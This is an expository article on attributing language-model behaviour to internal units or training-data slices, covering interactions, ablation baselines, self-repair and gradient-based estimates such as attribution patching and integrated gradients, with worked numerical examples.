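# Attributing model behaviour to many internal features or slices of training data at once

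## What is being attributed, and why separate scores can fail

In machine learning, attribution means explaining a trained model's behaviour by scoring the things that produced it. A modern language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters on a large body of text until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A behaviour can therefore be traced to the parts of the network that produced the answer or to the training data that shaped the parameters. Researchers developed separate methods for each, and a third family of methods that scores the words or pixels of the input. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that all these methods share a few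 techniques and differ mainly in what they score.

### Units and behaviour scores

A unit is any one thing that receives a score. Inside a network, it could be a neuron, which is a single number computed from the numbers in an earlier layer, or a larger part such as an attention head, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Neurons make awkward units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces for a given input) as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each learned direction is called a latent, and ideally it corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as text in French.

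For training data, the smallest unit of attribution is a single example, such as a document or an image with its label. Large training sets hold far too many examples to test one by one, so analysts often work with slices. A slice is a set of examples treated as one unit, such as everything from one source, everything on one topic, or a cluster of similar texts.

The behaviour also has to be expressed as a number, the behaviour score. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept both pictures and text. The models were given a picture of, for example, a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and the behaviour score was the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". A positive score meant that stored knowledge had outweighed the picture. The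 choice of score determines what can count as a contribution. With this one, an attention head that raises both logits by the same amount has a contribution of zero. Another common choice is the loss on a benchmark, a measure of error for which lower is better.

Many methods also rely on gradients. The gradient of the behaviour score lists the score's slope with respect to each quantity it depends on. If the slope for some neuron's activation is 3, then raising that activation by 0.01 raises the behaviour score by about 0.03. One or a few passes through the network yield all the slopes, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas testing units directly takes at least one run per unit. But a slope describes the effect of a small change, and removing a unit is usually a large change.

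### The subset function

For any subset $S$ of $n$ units, the subset function $v(S)$ is the behaviour score when the units in $S$ are kept and all the others are made absent. Almost everything in attribution is an attempt to learn something about $v$ without measuring it for every subset.

Removing an internal unit means ablating it, which replaces its activation with a baseline value, often zero. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as a gate on each attention head. The output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' contributions, and each gate multiplies one head's contribution by 1 or 0. Setting a gate to 0 removes the head's own contribution and also changes what every later layer receives, so the measured effect includes these downstream changes. The parameters don't change, and scoring a subset of heads takes one run of the model per input.

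For training data, absence means retraining the model without the data. This is a different kind of absence. After an ablation, the remaining parts are still the ones that training fitted to work alongside the missing part; after retraining, every parameter may have changed. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, define the effect of removing a group $G$ from the full training set $N$ as the score after retraining minus the score before, or $v(N \setminus G) - v(N)$. Their behaviour score is typically a loss, so a positive result means the group was helping. When a higher score is better, it is more convenient to count the amount lost. The leave-one-out effect of unit $i$ is then

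$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Each unit can be in or out, so $n$ units have $2^n$ subsets. Three units have 8 subsets, but 24 have about 16.8 million, which is too many to retrain a model for each. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) studied a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data. They trained a separate small model from scratch for each of 1,024 subsets, only 0.0061 per cent of the possibilities. Every method must therefore estimate from relatively few subsets or assume that $v$ has some simple structure, and most do both.

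### From additive scores to interactions

The simplest structure is additive. Write $z_i = 1$ if unit $i$ is present and $z_i = 0$ if it is absent. The additive model is

$$\hat v(z) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i z_i .$$

An additive model needs $n+1$ numbers where the full subset function needs $2^n$, and it is easy to interpret because unit $i$ adds $\theta_i$ whatever else is present. Anyone who computes one score per unit and adds the scores to predict a group's effect is using this model, however sophisticated the scoring method. Heidari and colleagues state this as a formal result, and Heo and colleagues make the same point about influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of removing a training example and retraining. The additivity comes from the approximation, and the true effect of retraining need not be additive.

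To let one unit's effect depend on another, one adds products:

$$v(z) = c_0 + \sum_i c_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij} z_i z_j + \sum_{i<j<k} c_{ijk} z_i z_j z_k + \cdots$$

This is the multilinear expansion. Every subset function has exactly one, so the formula assumes nothing about the model; the price is that it has $2^n$ coefficients. The coefficient for a pair is

$$c_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset),$$

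where $\emptyset$ is the empty set. This number is the interaction between the two units: the part of their joint effect that the sum of their separate effects misses. Suppose both units help to raise the score. If the interaction is negative, the units are redundant, meaning that they can stand in for each other. If it is positive, they are complementary, meaning that they have an effect only together, or a stronger one together. When the behaviour score is a loss the signs swap, which is why a positive interaction in Heo and colleagues indicates redundancy.

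Pairwise terms are not always enough. Heidari and colleagues consider a question that a model can answer only if it has learned two facts, each of which appears in two interchangeable slices. The subset function is $(z_1 + z_2 - z_1z_2)(z_3 + z_4 - z_3z_4)$, which expands to nine terms, including one that involves all four slices.

### Three units, eight values

A small case shows how separate scores go wrong. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each equal 1 when the unit is present and 0 when it is absent, and let

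$$v = 6(a + b - ab) + 4ac.$$

For example, $a$ and $b$ could be two attention heads that can each supply the right answer, and $c$ could be a head that strengthens the output of $a$ but does nothing without it. The same formula would fit two near-duplicate documents and a third that helps only in combination with the first.

| Units present | $6(a+b-ab)$ | $4ac$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
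| a | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| b | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| a, c | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| b, c | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| a, b, c | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The expansion is $6a + 6b - 6ab + 4ac$. The interaction of −6 between $a$ and $b$ means they are redundant, and the interaction of +4 between $a$ and $c$ means they are complementary.

Removing one unit at a time from the full set gives leave-one-out effects of 4 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 4 for $c$, which sum to 8, though the total to explain is 10. Adding one unit at a time to the empty set gives effects of 6, 6 and 0, which sum to 12. Unit $b$ scores zero by the first measure and ties for the highest score by the second, and $c$ does the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same pattern using logic gates. If two parts feed an AND gate, which needs both inputs, disrupting one part at a time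 reveals both parts and restoring one at a time reveals neither. The reverse is true of an OR gate, which needs only one input.

Leave-one-out effects work less well for groups. Removing $a$ and $b$ together lowers the score by 10, but their leave-one-out effects add up to 4. Removing $a$ and $c$ together lowers it by 4, but their effects add up to 8. The sum is too low for the redundant pair and too high for the complementary pair, so no single correction factor would fix both. The sums are wrong because the effect of each unit depends on which others are present. Adding $a$ raises the score by 6 if neither $b$ nor $c is present, by 0 if only $b$ is, by 10 if only $c$ is, and by 4 if both are. An additive model has to use one number in place of these four.

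Gradients have the same problem. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the slopes of the formula when all three equal 1 are 4, 0 and 4. These match the leave-one-out effects, so unit $b$ still gets no credit.

### Redundant and complementary units in real models

Trained networks contain much redundancy. In Qwen-VL 7B, one of the models Lietzow and colleagues studied, ablating a group of 21 attention heads switched the answer from stored knowledge to the colour in the picture in 68.4 per cent of cases. In 85.5 per cent of those cases, no single head in the group could produce the switch alone. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time would have missed most of the effect. The degree of redundancy varied between model families.

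Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three patterns in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task of finishing a sentence with the right name. They sorted connections between the model's parts into AND, OR and additive types, then removed one or two connections leading into the same part. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little. For additive connections, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. Some of this agreement follows from the method, because the sorting used closely related interventions. They also found, perhaps more informatively, that OR connections came almost exclusively from parts with the same function, and AND connections typically from parts with different functions.

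Near-duplicates are the obvious case of redundancy in training data. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of complementary training images from an image classifier. For a test picture of an automobile, they included a sports car with a similar low chassis, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle. Together, such images help define the boundary between classes, which none of them could do alone. Heo and colleagues derive a matching rule for a simple two-class classifier, in which similar examples are redundant if they share a label and complementary if they don't.

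The additive model can still be useful. Butler and colleagues found that attention heads in early layers contributed largely independently on a set of history questions, and that interactions mattered more in later layers. Heidari and colleagues also report mixed evidence. On their 24-group task, which they built to contain strong interactions, doubling the number of observed subsets from 512 to 1,024 reduced the additive model's normalised error only from 0.687 to 0.669 (0 would be perfect prediction), because more data cannot make an additive formula represent interactions. On a more ordinary fine-tuning task (further training of an existing model), the additive model did worse than a single model with interactions, but only modestly, explaining 58 per cent of the variation between unseen subsets against 67 per cent.

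### What "contribution" can mean

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of attribution methods first built for input features, treats them as different ways to summarise one set function. Some remove a single feature from the full set, some add one to the empty set, some fit an additive model, and others search for a small set with a large effect. Part of the confusion arises because the word "attribution" covers all of these summaries, though they answer different questions. In the three-unit example, each question has a different answer.

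The leave-one-out effect measures what deleting a single unit would change, which is what someone planning to delete it wants to know. For $b$ the effect is 0, but this does not imply that $b$ is idle, or that it will still be safe to delete after $a$ has been deleted.

Someone who wants to pay data suppliers, or to report what percentage of a behaviour each unit accounts for, needs shares that add up to the total of 10. The leave-one-out effects add up to 8, and the effects of adding each unit alone add up to 12. Dividing the total requires a rule for splitting credit for joint effects, such as the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a unit over every order in which the units could be added.

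Someone who wants a small working explanation needs to know which small set of units is enough to produce the behaviour. Here $a$ and $c$ give the full 10 without $b$. Ranking units by separate scores can miss this set, because $a$ and $b$ score highest when added alone but together reach only 6. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the same weakness in methods that select the top-scoring training examples, which tend to count near-duplicates several times.

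A sufficient set can also leave out parts that matter. With $a$ and $c$ removed, $b$ still produces a score of 6. The smallest set whose removal brings the score to 0 is $a$ and $b$, which leaves out $c$. Chen and colleagues prove this more generally for circuits of gates. The smallest set that reproduces the behaviour contains every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate.

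## Removing internal parts and how the model compensates

Ablation is the most direct way to measure the subset function inside a network. The researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the behaviour score, then runs it again on the same prompt but replaces the chosen unit's activation with a baseline value. Every later layer recomputes its output from the altered input. The unit's measured effect is the difference between the two scores.

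Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka Attribution* that ablation can require too much compute to be feasible, because each ablation needs its own forward pass (a run of the model from input to output). The method is practical for a few hundred attention heads but not for millions of latents. To ablate a latent, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, would replace the part of the activation that lies along the latent's direction with its average over many prompts. Their sparse autoencoder typically has 2 million latents, so they use gradients to approximate the result of each ablation.

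### Choosing the baseline

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common baselines and adds a new one, optimal ablation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a set of prompts. Resample ablation copies the value from another prompt picked at random. Counterfactual ablation copies it from a matched prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the same sentence with other names. Optimal ablation uses the single constant that keeps the model's outputs as close as possible, on average, to the original ones.

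Suppose three equally common prompts give a neuron activations of 2, 4 and 9. A later neuron turns an activation $h$ into a score of $h-3$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the original scores are 0, 1 and 6. The table shows the effect of ablating the first neuron on the third prompt. The second prompt is the matched prompt, and the optimal constant is the one that minimizes squared error.

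| Baseline | Replacement value | New score | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Counterfactual | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Resample | 2, 4 or 9 | 0, 1 or 6 | 6, 5 or 0 (average 3.67) |
| Optimal | 5.33 | 2.33 | 3.67 |

Every row uses the same neuron and prompt, but the effect ranges from 0 to 6 depending on the baseline. An ablation result therefore means little unless the researcher states which baseline they used.

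Li and Janson explain such differences by separating two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes the unit's information about the current prompt, and what they call spoofing, in which the replacement value adds misleading information. For example, if a head's output is replaced with its output from a prompt about Paris while the other heads still carry information about Rome, later layers receive conflicting information, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

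Nearly any replacement creates a state that does not occur in ordinary use. A neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing it alone gives a combination that no prompt would produce and that the later layers were not trained to handle. Models trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, are a partial exception because their later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. But dropout also encourages a model to spread the same computation over many units, which makes each unit look less important.

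Li and Janson compared ablation baselines on parts of GPT-2 small using the indirect-object task, in which the model has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median part, optimal ablation caused 11.1 per cent of the loss that zero ablation caused, 17.7 per cent of the loss from resampling and 33.0 per cent of the loss from mean ablation. They conclude that most of what the older baselines measured was spoofing. Optimal ablation had to cause the least loss by definition, since no replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant. The ranking of the parts is better evidence. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

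Optimal ablation has drawbacks too. The constant has to be trained. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, Mueller and colleagues start from the mean and adjust it for up to 1,000 steps. Li and Janson also warn that the constant may make the model use mechanisms it did not previously rely on for the task. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without a unit, which can differ from how much the unit normally contributes. Counterfactual ablation avoids the training but needs matched prompts, which are hard to write for anything less regular than a sentence template.

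### Direct and total effects

Each attention head and each MLP layer (a block of neurons that processes every token position separately) adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. At the end, the model rescales the sum to a standard size (layer normalisation) and converts it into logits. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much a head's own output adds to the logit of the correct token, which is called the head's direct effect. If the rescaling is held fixed, the researcher can calculate this for every head from a single forward pass.

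Ablation measures a component's total effect, which includes both its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through changes in later layers. An early head that only supplies information to later heads may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect.

For a head that does have a large direct effect, one would expect ablation to do at least that much damage, since it removes the head's own contribution and also deprives later layers of an input. Often it does less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the difference self-repair:

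$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and self-repair

The first known case came from the indirect-object task. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues found a group of "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output. When they disabled these heads, other heads, which they called "backup name movers", began copying the name even though they do not normally do so.

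McDougall and colleagues, in *Copy Suppression* (2023), found that backup heads explain only part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small. The model also has heads that work by a different mechanism, lowering the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. With the three name movers ablated, these heads had less to suppress, and two of them accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit of the leading token, also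 reduced it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was responsible for backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, because whole layers are a crude unit and factual prompts are a narrow sample. They used a million tokens for Pythia-1B and repeated the test on other model families. Self-repair appeared in many of the later layers, but it was incomplete and very noisy. Even for the same head, it could range from almost nothing on one token to more than the head's whole direct effect on another. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain it.

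### Real redundancy or a by-product of ablation?

Models compensate for a removed head as if they had a safety mechanism, even though no head is ever missing in an ordinary run. McGrath and colleagues found this puzzling and wondered whether training occasionally breaks parts of the network, which would make robustness useful. Rushing and Nanda considered the possibility that some self-repair is a side effect of the ablation.

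Their clearest example is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Heads that support the same answer tend to write in similar directions, so removing one of them shrinks the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the divisor before and after the ablation. For a head followed only by the normalisation,

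$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose that the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. This is less than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. This effect also depends on the baseline used for ablation. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91 per cent under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the normalisation fixed.

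Apparent repair can also occur because a later part was already working against the ablated one. If one unit adds 1 to the score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first unit also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like this, and recent work suggests that such opposition is common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even in ordinary runs without ablation. When they scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's correction grew or shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the output altogether, the next layer often wrote in the missing direction itself, though they caution that a layer's output is never entirely absent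 in normal use. The pattern was also absent from GPT-2, the family in which backup heads were discovered, so it can't be the whole explanation for apparent repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is always present and that ablation only makes it visible. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict. They then varied this signal in steps, measured as doses. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on a true statement and the matching false one, and a dose of −1 swaps in the value from the matching statement. On this scale, zero ablation and mean ablation are doses of unknown size that vary from prompt to prompt.

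Ahmad and colleagues found that later units respond gradually as the signal weakens, whereas true emergency backups would do nothing until it fell below some level and then switch on. Of 81 later units, 68 had responses that reliably followed a straight line, and 52 of these gave more support to the verdict as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at other doses with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. In the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads they could test also contributed more as the signal fell. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked on the true-or-false task.

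This is good evidence against a switch, but it doesn't rule out redundancy. A unit can still substitute for another if its support rises steadily as the other's falls, and some of the units that Ahmad and colleagues highlight went from opposing the verdict to supporting it at strong enough doses. The 81 units were chosen because their outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units or tasks.

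Independent evidence suggests that some backups are real. Rushing and Nanda observed backup name movers copying names in more general text with nothing ablated. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read, the backups began copying names as well. Compensation also occurs after damage other than ablation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low precision. The heads stayed active but lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, while the output fell by only 0.54. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a vision model with random disturbances of the same size and reports that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed.

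Gupta and colleagues also measured how much each mechanism contributes. Their behaviour score is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, and they split the damage exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$H$ is the fall in the score and $D$ is the direct contribution lost with the ablated heads. $R$ is the part restored because suppressing heads subtract less, $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. When ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression ($R$) supplied 0.32 and the other heads and MLP layers ($B$) supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation ($N$). The 0.51 may include further units that only stopped opposing the answer, so backups alone may not account for it.

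Normalisation accounts for much less here than in Rushing and Nanda's estimate. One likely reason is that rescaling multiplies the existing behaviour score, and the score here, the difference between the logits of two plausible names, is often much smaller than the logit of a single token.

Most of the early evidence came from small models, and Gupta and colleagues found that larger models repair less of the damage. They compared six Pythia models trained on the same data, each with enough heads ablated to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, ending slightly above its original score, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored about 0.12. The small model restored more partly because it had more suppression to release, about 25 per cent of its original score compared with 5 per cent in the large model. They saw the same trend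 in a second model family, though only on this task. If the trend holds more widely, single ablations may be less misleading in large models than the early studies implied.

### Removing pairs and groups

Ablating a second unit can show what kind of compensation took place. For example, if unit $a$ has a direct effect of 1, unit $b$ could be either a backup that adds 0.7 only when $a$ is missing or a counterweight that subtracts 0.7 only when $a$ is present.

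| Units removed | Score if $b$ is a backup | Score if $b$ is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.3 |
| a | 0.7 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 |

Removing $a$ alone lowers the score by 0.3 in both cases, so self-repair is 0.7 in both. The interaction, measured by removal from the full set $N$, is

$$v(N) - v(N\setminus\{a\}) - v(N\setminus\{b\}) + v(N\setminus\{a,b\}),$$

and this also comes to −0.7 in both cases. A negative interaction therefore does not prove redundancy. What separates the cases is the effect of removing $b$ after $a$ has gone: the score falls from 0.7 to 0 if $b$ is a backup and does not change if $b$ is a counterweight.

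Testing every pair soon takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so ablating each head alone takes 144 forward passes per prompt, and ablating every pair takes 10,296. A dictionary of 2 million latents has about 2 trillion pairs. Resample ablation multiplies the number of forward passes by the number of replacement values drawn.

Ablating a group takes one forward pass whatever its size, so the hard part is choosing the group. Picking the units with the largest single-ablation effects can miss units that have good substitutes, because the substitutes compensate when one unit is removed, as with the 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B. Gupta and colleagues instead ranked heads by direct effect, which avoids this problem but overlooks early heads that affect the output only through later ones. Another option is to ablate one unit, see which later units' direct effects change, and test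 only those as candidates to ablate with it. Gradient descent can also be used to search over groups by learning a mask that selects which units to ablate.

Removing larger groups of parts also takes the model further from its normal states. In GPT-2 XL, normalisation at first restored some of the lost score, but beyond about 140 ablated heads it lowered the score slightly further. A large drop after removing many heads at once may therefore come partly from pushing the model out of its normal states.

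## Scoring millions of internal features with gradients

The compute needed to ablate units one at a time grows quickly as the units get smaller. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, uses the gradient to estimate the effects of all these ablations at once.

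### The first-order estimate

Let $m(h)$ be the behaviour score when a unit's activation is $h$ and the model recomputes everything after it. If the baseline value is $h_0$, ablation lowers the score by $m(h) - m(h_0)$. Close to $h$, the function is roughly a straight line with slope $m'(h)$, so $m(h_0) \approx m(h) + (h_0 - h)\,m'(h)$. Rearranging gives

$$m(h) - m(h_0) \approx (h - h_0)\, m'(h).$$

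The estimated effect is the activation difference times the gradient. If a unit has several numbers, such as the output of an attention head, the estimate is the sum of these products over all of them.

This is fast because one backward pass computes the slope for every unit in the network. The pass starts at the behaviour score and applies the chain rule back through the layers. If the baseline is already known, such as the mean, scoring every unit takes one forward and one backward pass. Using a matched prompt as the baseline adds a second forward pass to collect the replacement values.

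If $g$ is the gradient with respect to a layer's whole activation vector and $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, the slope along that latent is the dot product $g \cdot d_i$. The same $g$ therefore gives the slope for every latent in the dictionary, with no extra passes through the model.

Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the units by estimated effect, then ablating the top ones to measure their actual effects. This identifies units whose effects were overestimated. Underestimated units are harder to find, so the researchers also suggest ablating random subsets of the remaining units to check for important ones.

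### Where the straight line fails

The estimate is poor when the function bends between the two activations. The toy neuron in the previous section turned an activation $h$ into a score of $h-3$ when $h$ is above 3 and 0 otherwise. At an activation of 9 the slope is 1, so the estimated effect of zero ablation is 9. The true effect is 6, because the score stays at 0 below $h=3$ while the linear approximation keeps falling.

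A bend in the function can also make the estimate miss a unit's effect entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the function is saturated, so its slope and the estimated effect are both 0, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output by 1.

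Attention heads often saturate in this way. A head scores each earlier token by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Once one token has nearly all the weight, a small change to the query barely changes the weights, but replacing the query may change them completely. Kramár and colleagues found many influential queries and keys in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had ranked far too low. To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly with the replaced query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

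Kramár and colleagues also found units whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. Self-repair makes these near-cancellations likely. To keep the effects from cancelling, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. The average no longer shows whether a unit raised or lowered the score.

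None of this helps with redundancy. In the three-unit example, $v = 6(a+b-ab)+4ac$, the slopes of 4, 0 and 4 already equal the leave-one-out effects, so a more accurate estimate of those effects would still give $b$ a score of zero.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to score input features such as pixels and words, and researchers later applied it to internal units. It averages the slope along the straight path from the baseline $x'$ to the actual values $x$:

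$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

For the saturated function, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the correct effect. With several inputs, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

On the straight path from the empty set to the full set in the three-unit example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ all equal $t$. The slopes are

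$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial a} = 6 - 6b + 4c = 6-2t, \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial b} = 6-6a = 6-6t, \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial c} = 4a = 4t.$$

Their averages as $t$ goes from 0 to 1 are 5, 3 and 2, which add up to the total of 10. In effect, the method splits each interaction equally between the units involved. Unit $b$ gets its separate effect of 6 minus half of its overlap with $a$, and $c$ gets half of the 4 that it and $a$ produce together.

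These scores divide up the total, but they are still additive and can't predict what happens when units are removed:

| Units removed | True fall in $v$ | Sum of slopes at the full set | Sum of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| a, b | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| a, c | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| a, b, c | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Integrated gradients does better on the two pairs but worse on $b$ alone, where its score of 3 does not equal the effect of deleting $b$.

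The split also depends on the choice of path. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. But averaging over many paths can also satisfy this condition and give different answers. Their example is the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Along the straight path, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. Switching the inputs on one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the uniqueness proofs all fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

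Arora and colleagues describe a common way to apply the method inside a network. It moves the model's input in steps from one prompt to another, averages the gradient at each unit over those steps, and multiplies the average by the change in that unit's activation. Internal activations may not change in a straight line even when the input does, so the scores may not add up exactly. Adding scores across successive layers would also count the same signal more than once. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, and Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for input features.

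### Changing the backward pass

A cheaper repair keeps the single backward pass but changes how it treats certain operations. The idea comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, using rules meant to keep the total constant. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use these rules for attribution patching. They still multiply the activation difference by a slope, but the slope comes from a backward pass that treats some quantities as constants:

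| Operation | Quantity held constant |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | the divisor |
| Attention | the attention weights |
| Smooth activation function | the factor by which it multiplies its input |
| Product of two activations | half of the product |

The rule leaves the forward pass unchanged. For an activation function, it replaces the slope at the current point with the slope of the line from zero to that point. For a single function with a baseline of zero, this gives the exact effect, even where the ordinary slope is misleading.

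*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows why gradient estimates need correcting for products. Suppose an activation of 3 feeds both sides of a product, multiplied by 4 on one side and by 5 on the other. The product is $12 \times 15 = 180$, so setting the activation to 0 removes 180. Multiplying the activation by its ordinary gradient gives $3 \times (4 \times 15 + 5 \times 12) = 360$, because this counts the full product once for each side. Halving the gradient corrects this. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this correction is too crude when a unit contributes much more to one side than to the other.

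Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real ablations on 100 pairs of prompts from the indirect-object task. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. They also used RelP to select latents in Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject, and the selected sets reproduced the behaviour about as well as sets chosen by integrated gradients with ten steps. Both tests used template sentences with one-word answers, so it remains unclear how well the rules work for longer outputs.

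The scores from relevance propagation can also depend on which rule a researcher chooses for each operation. Holding the attention weights constant, for example, removes any credit a unit would get for changing where a head attends. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the method can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This matters less for internal units, since a researcher who studies them wants to know how a particular network produces its answer.

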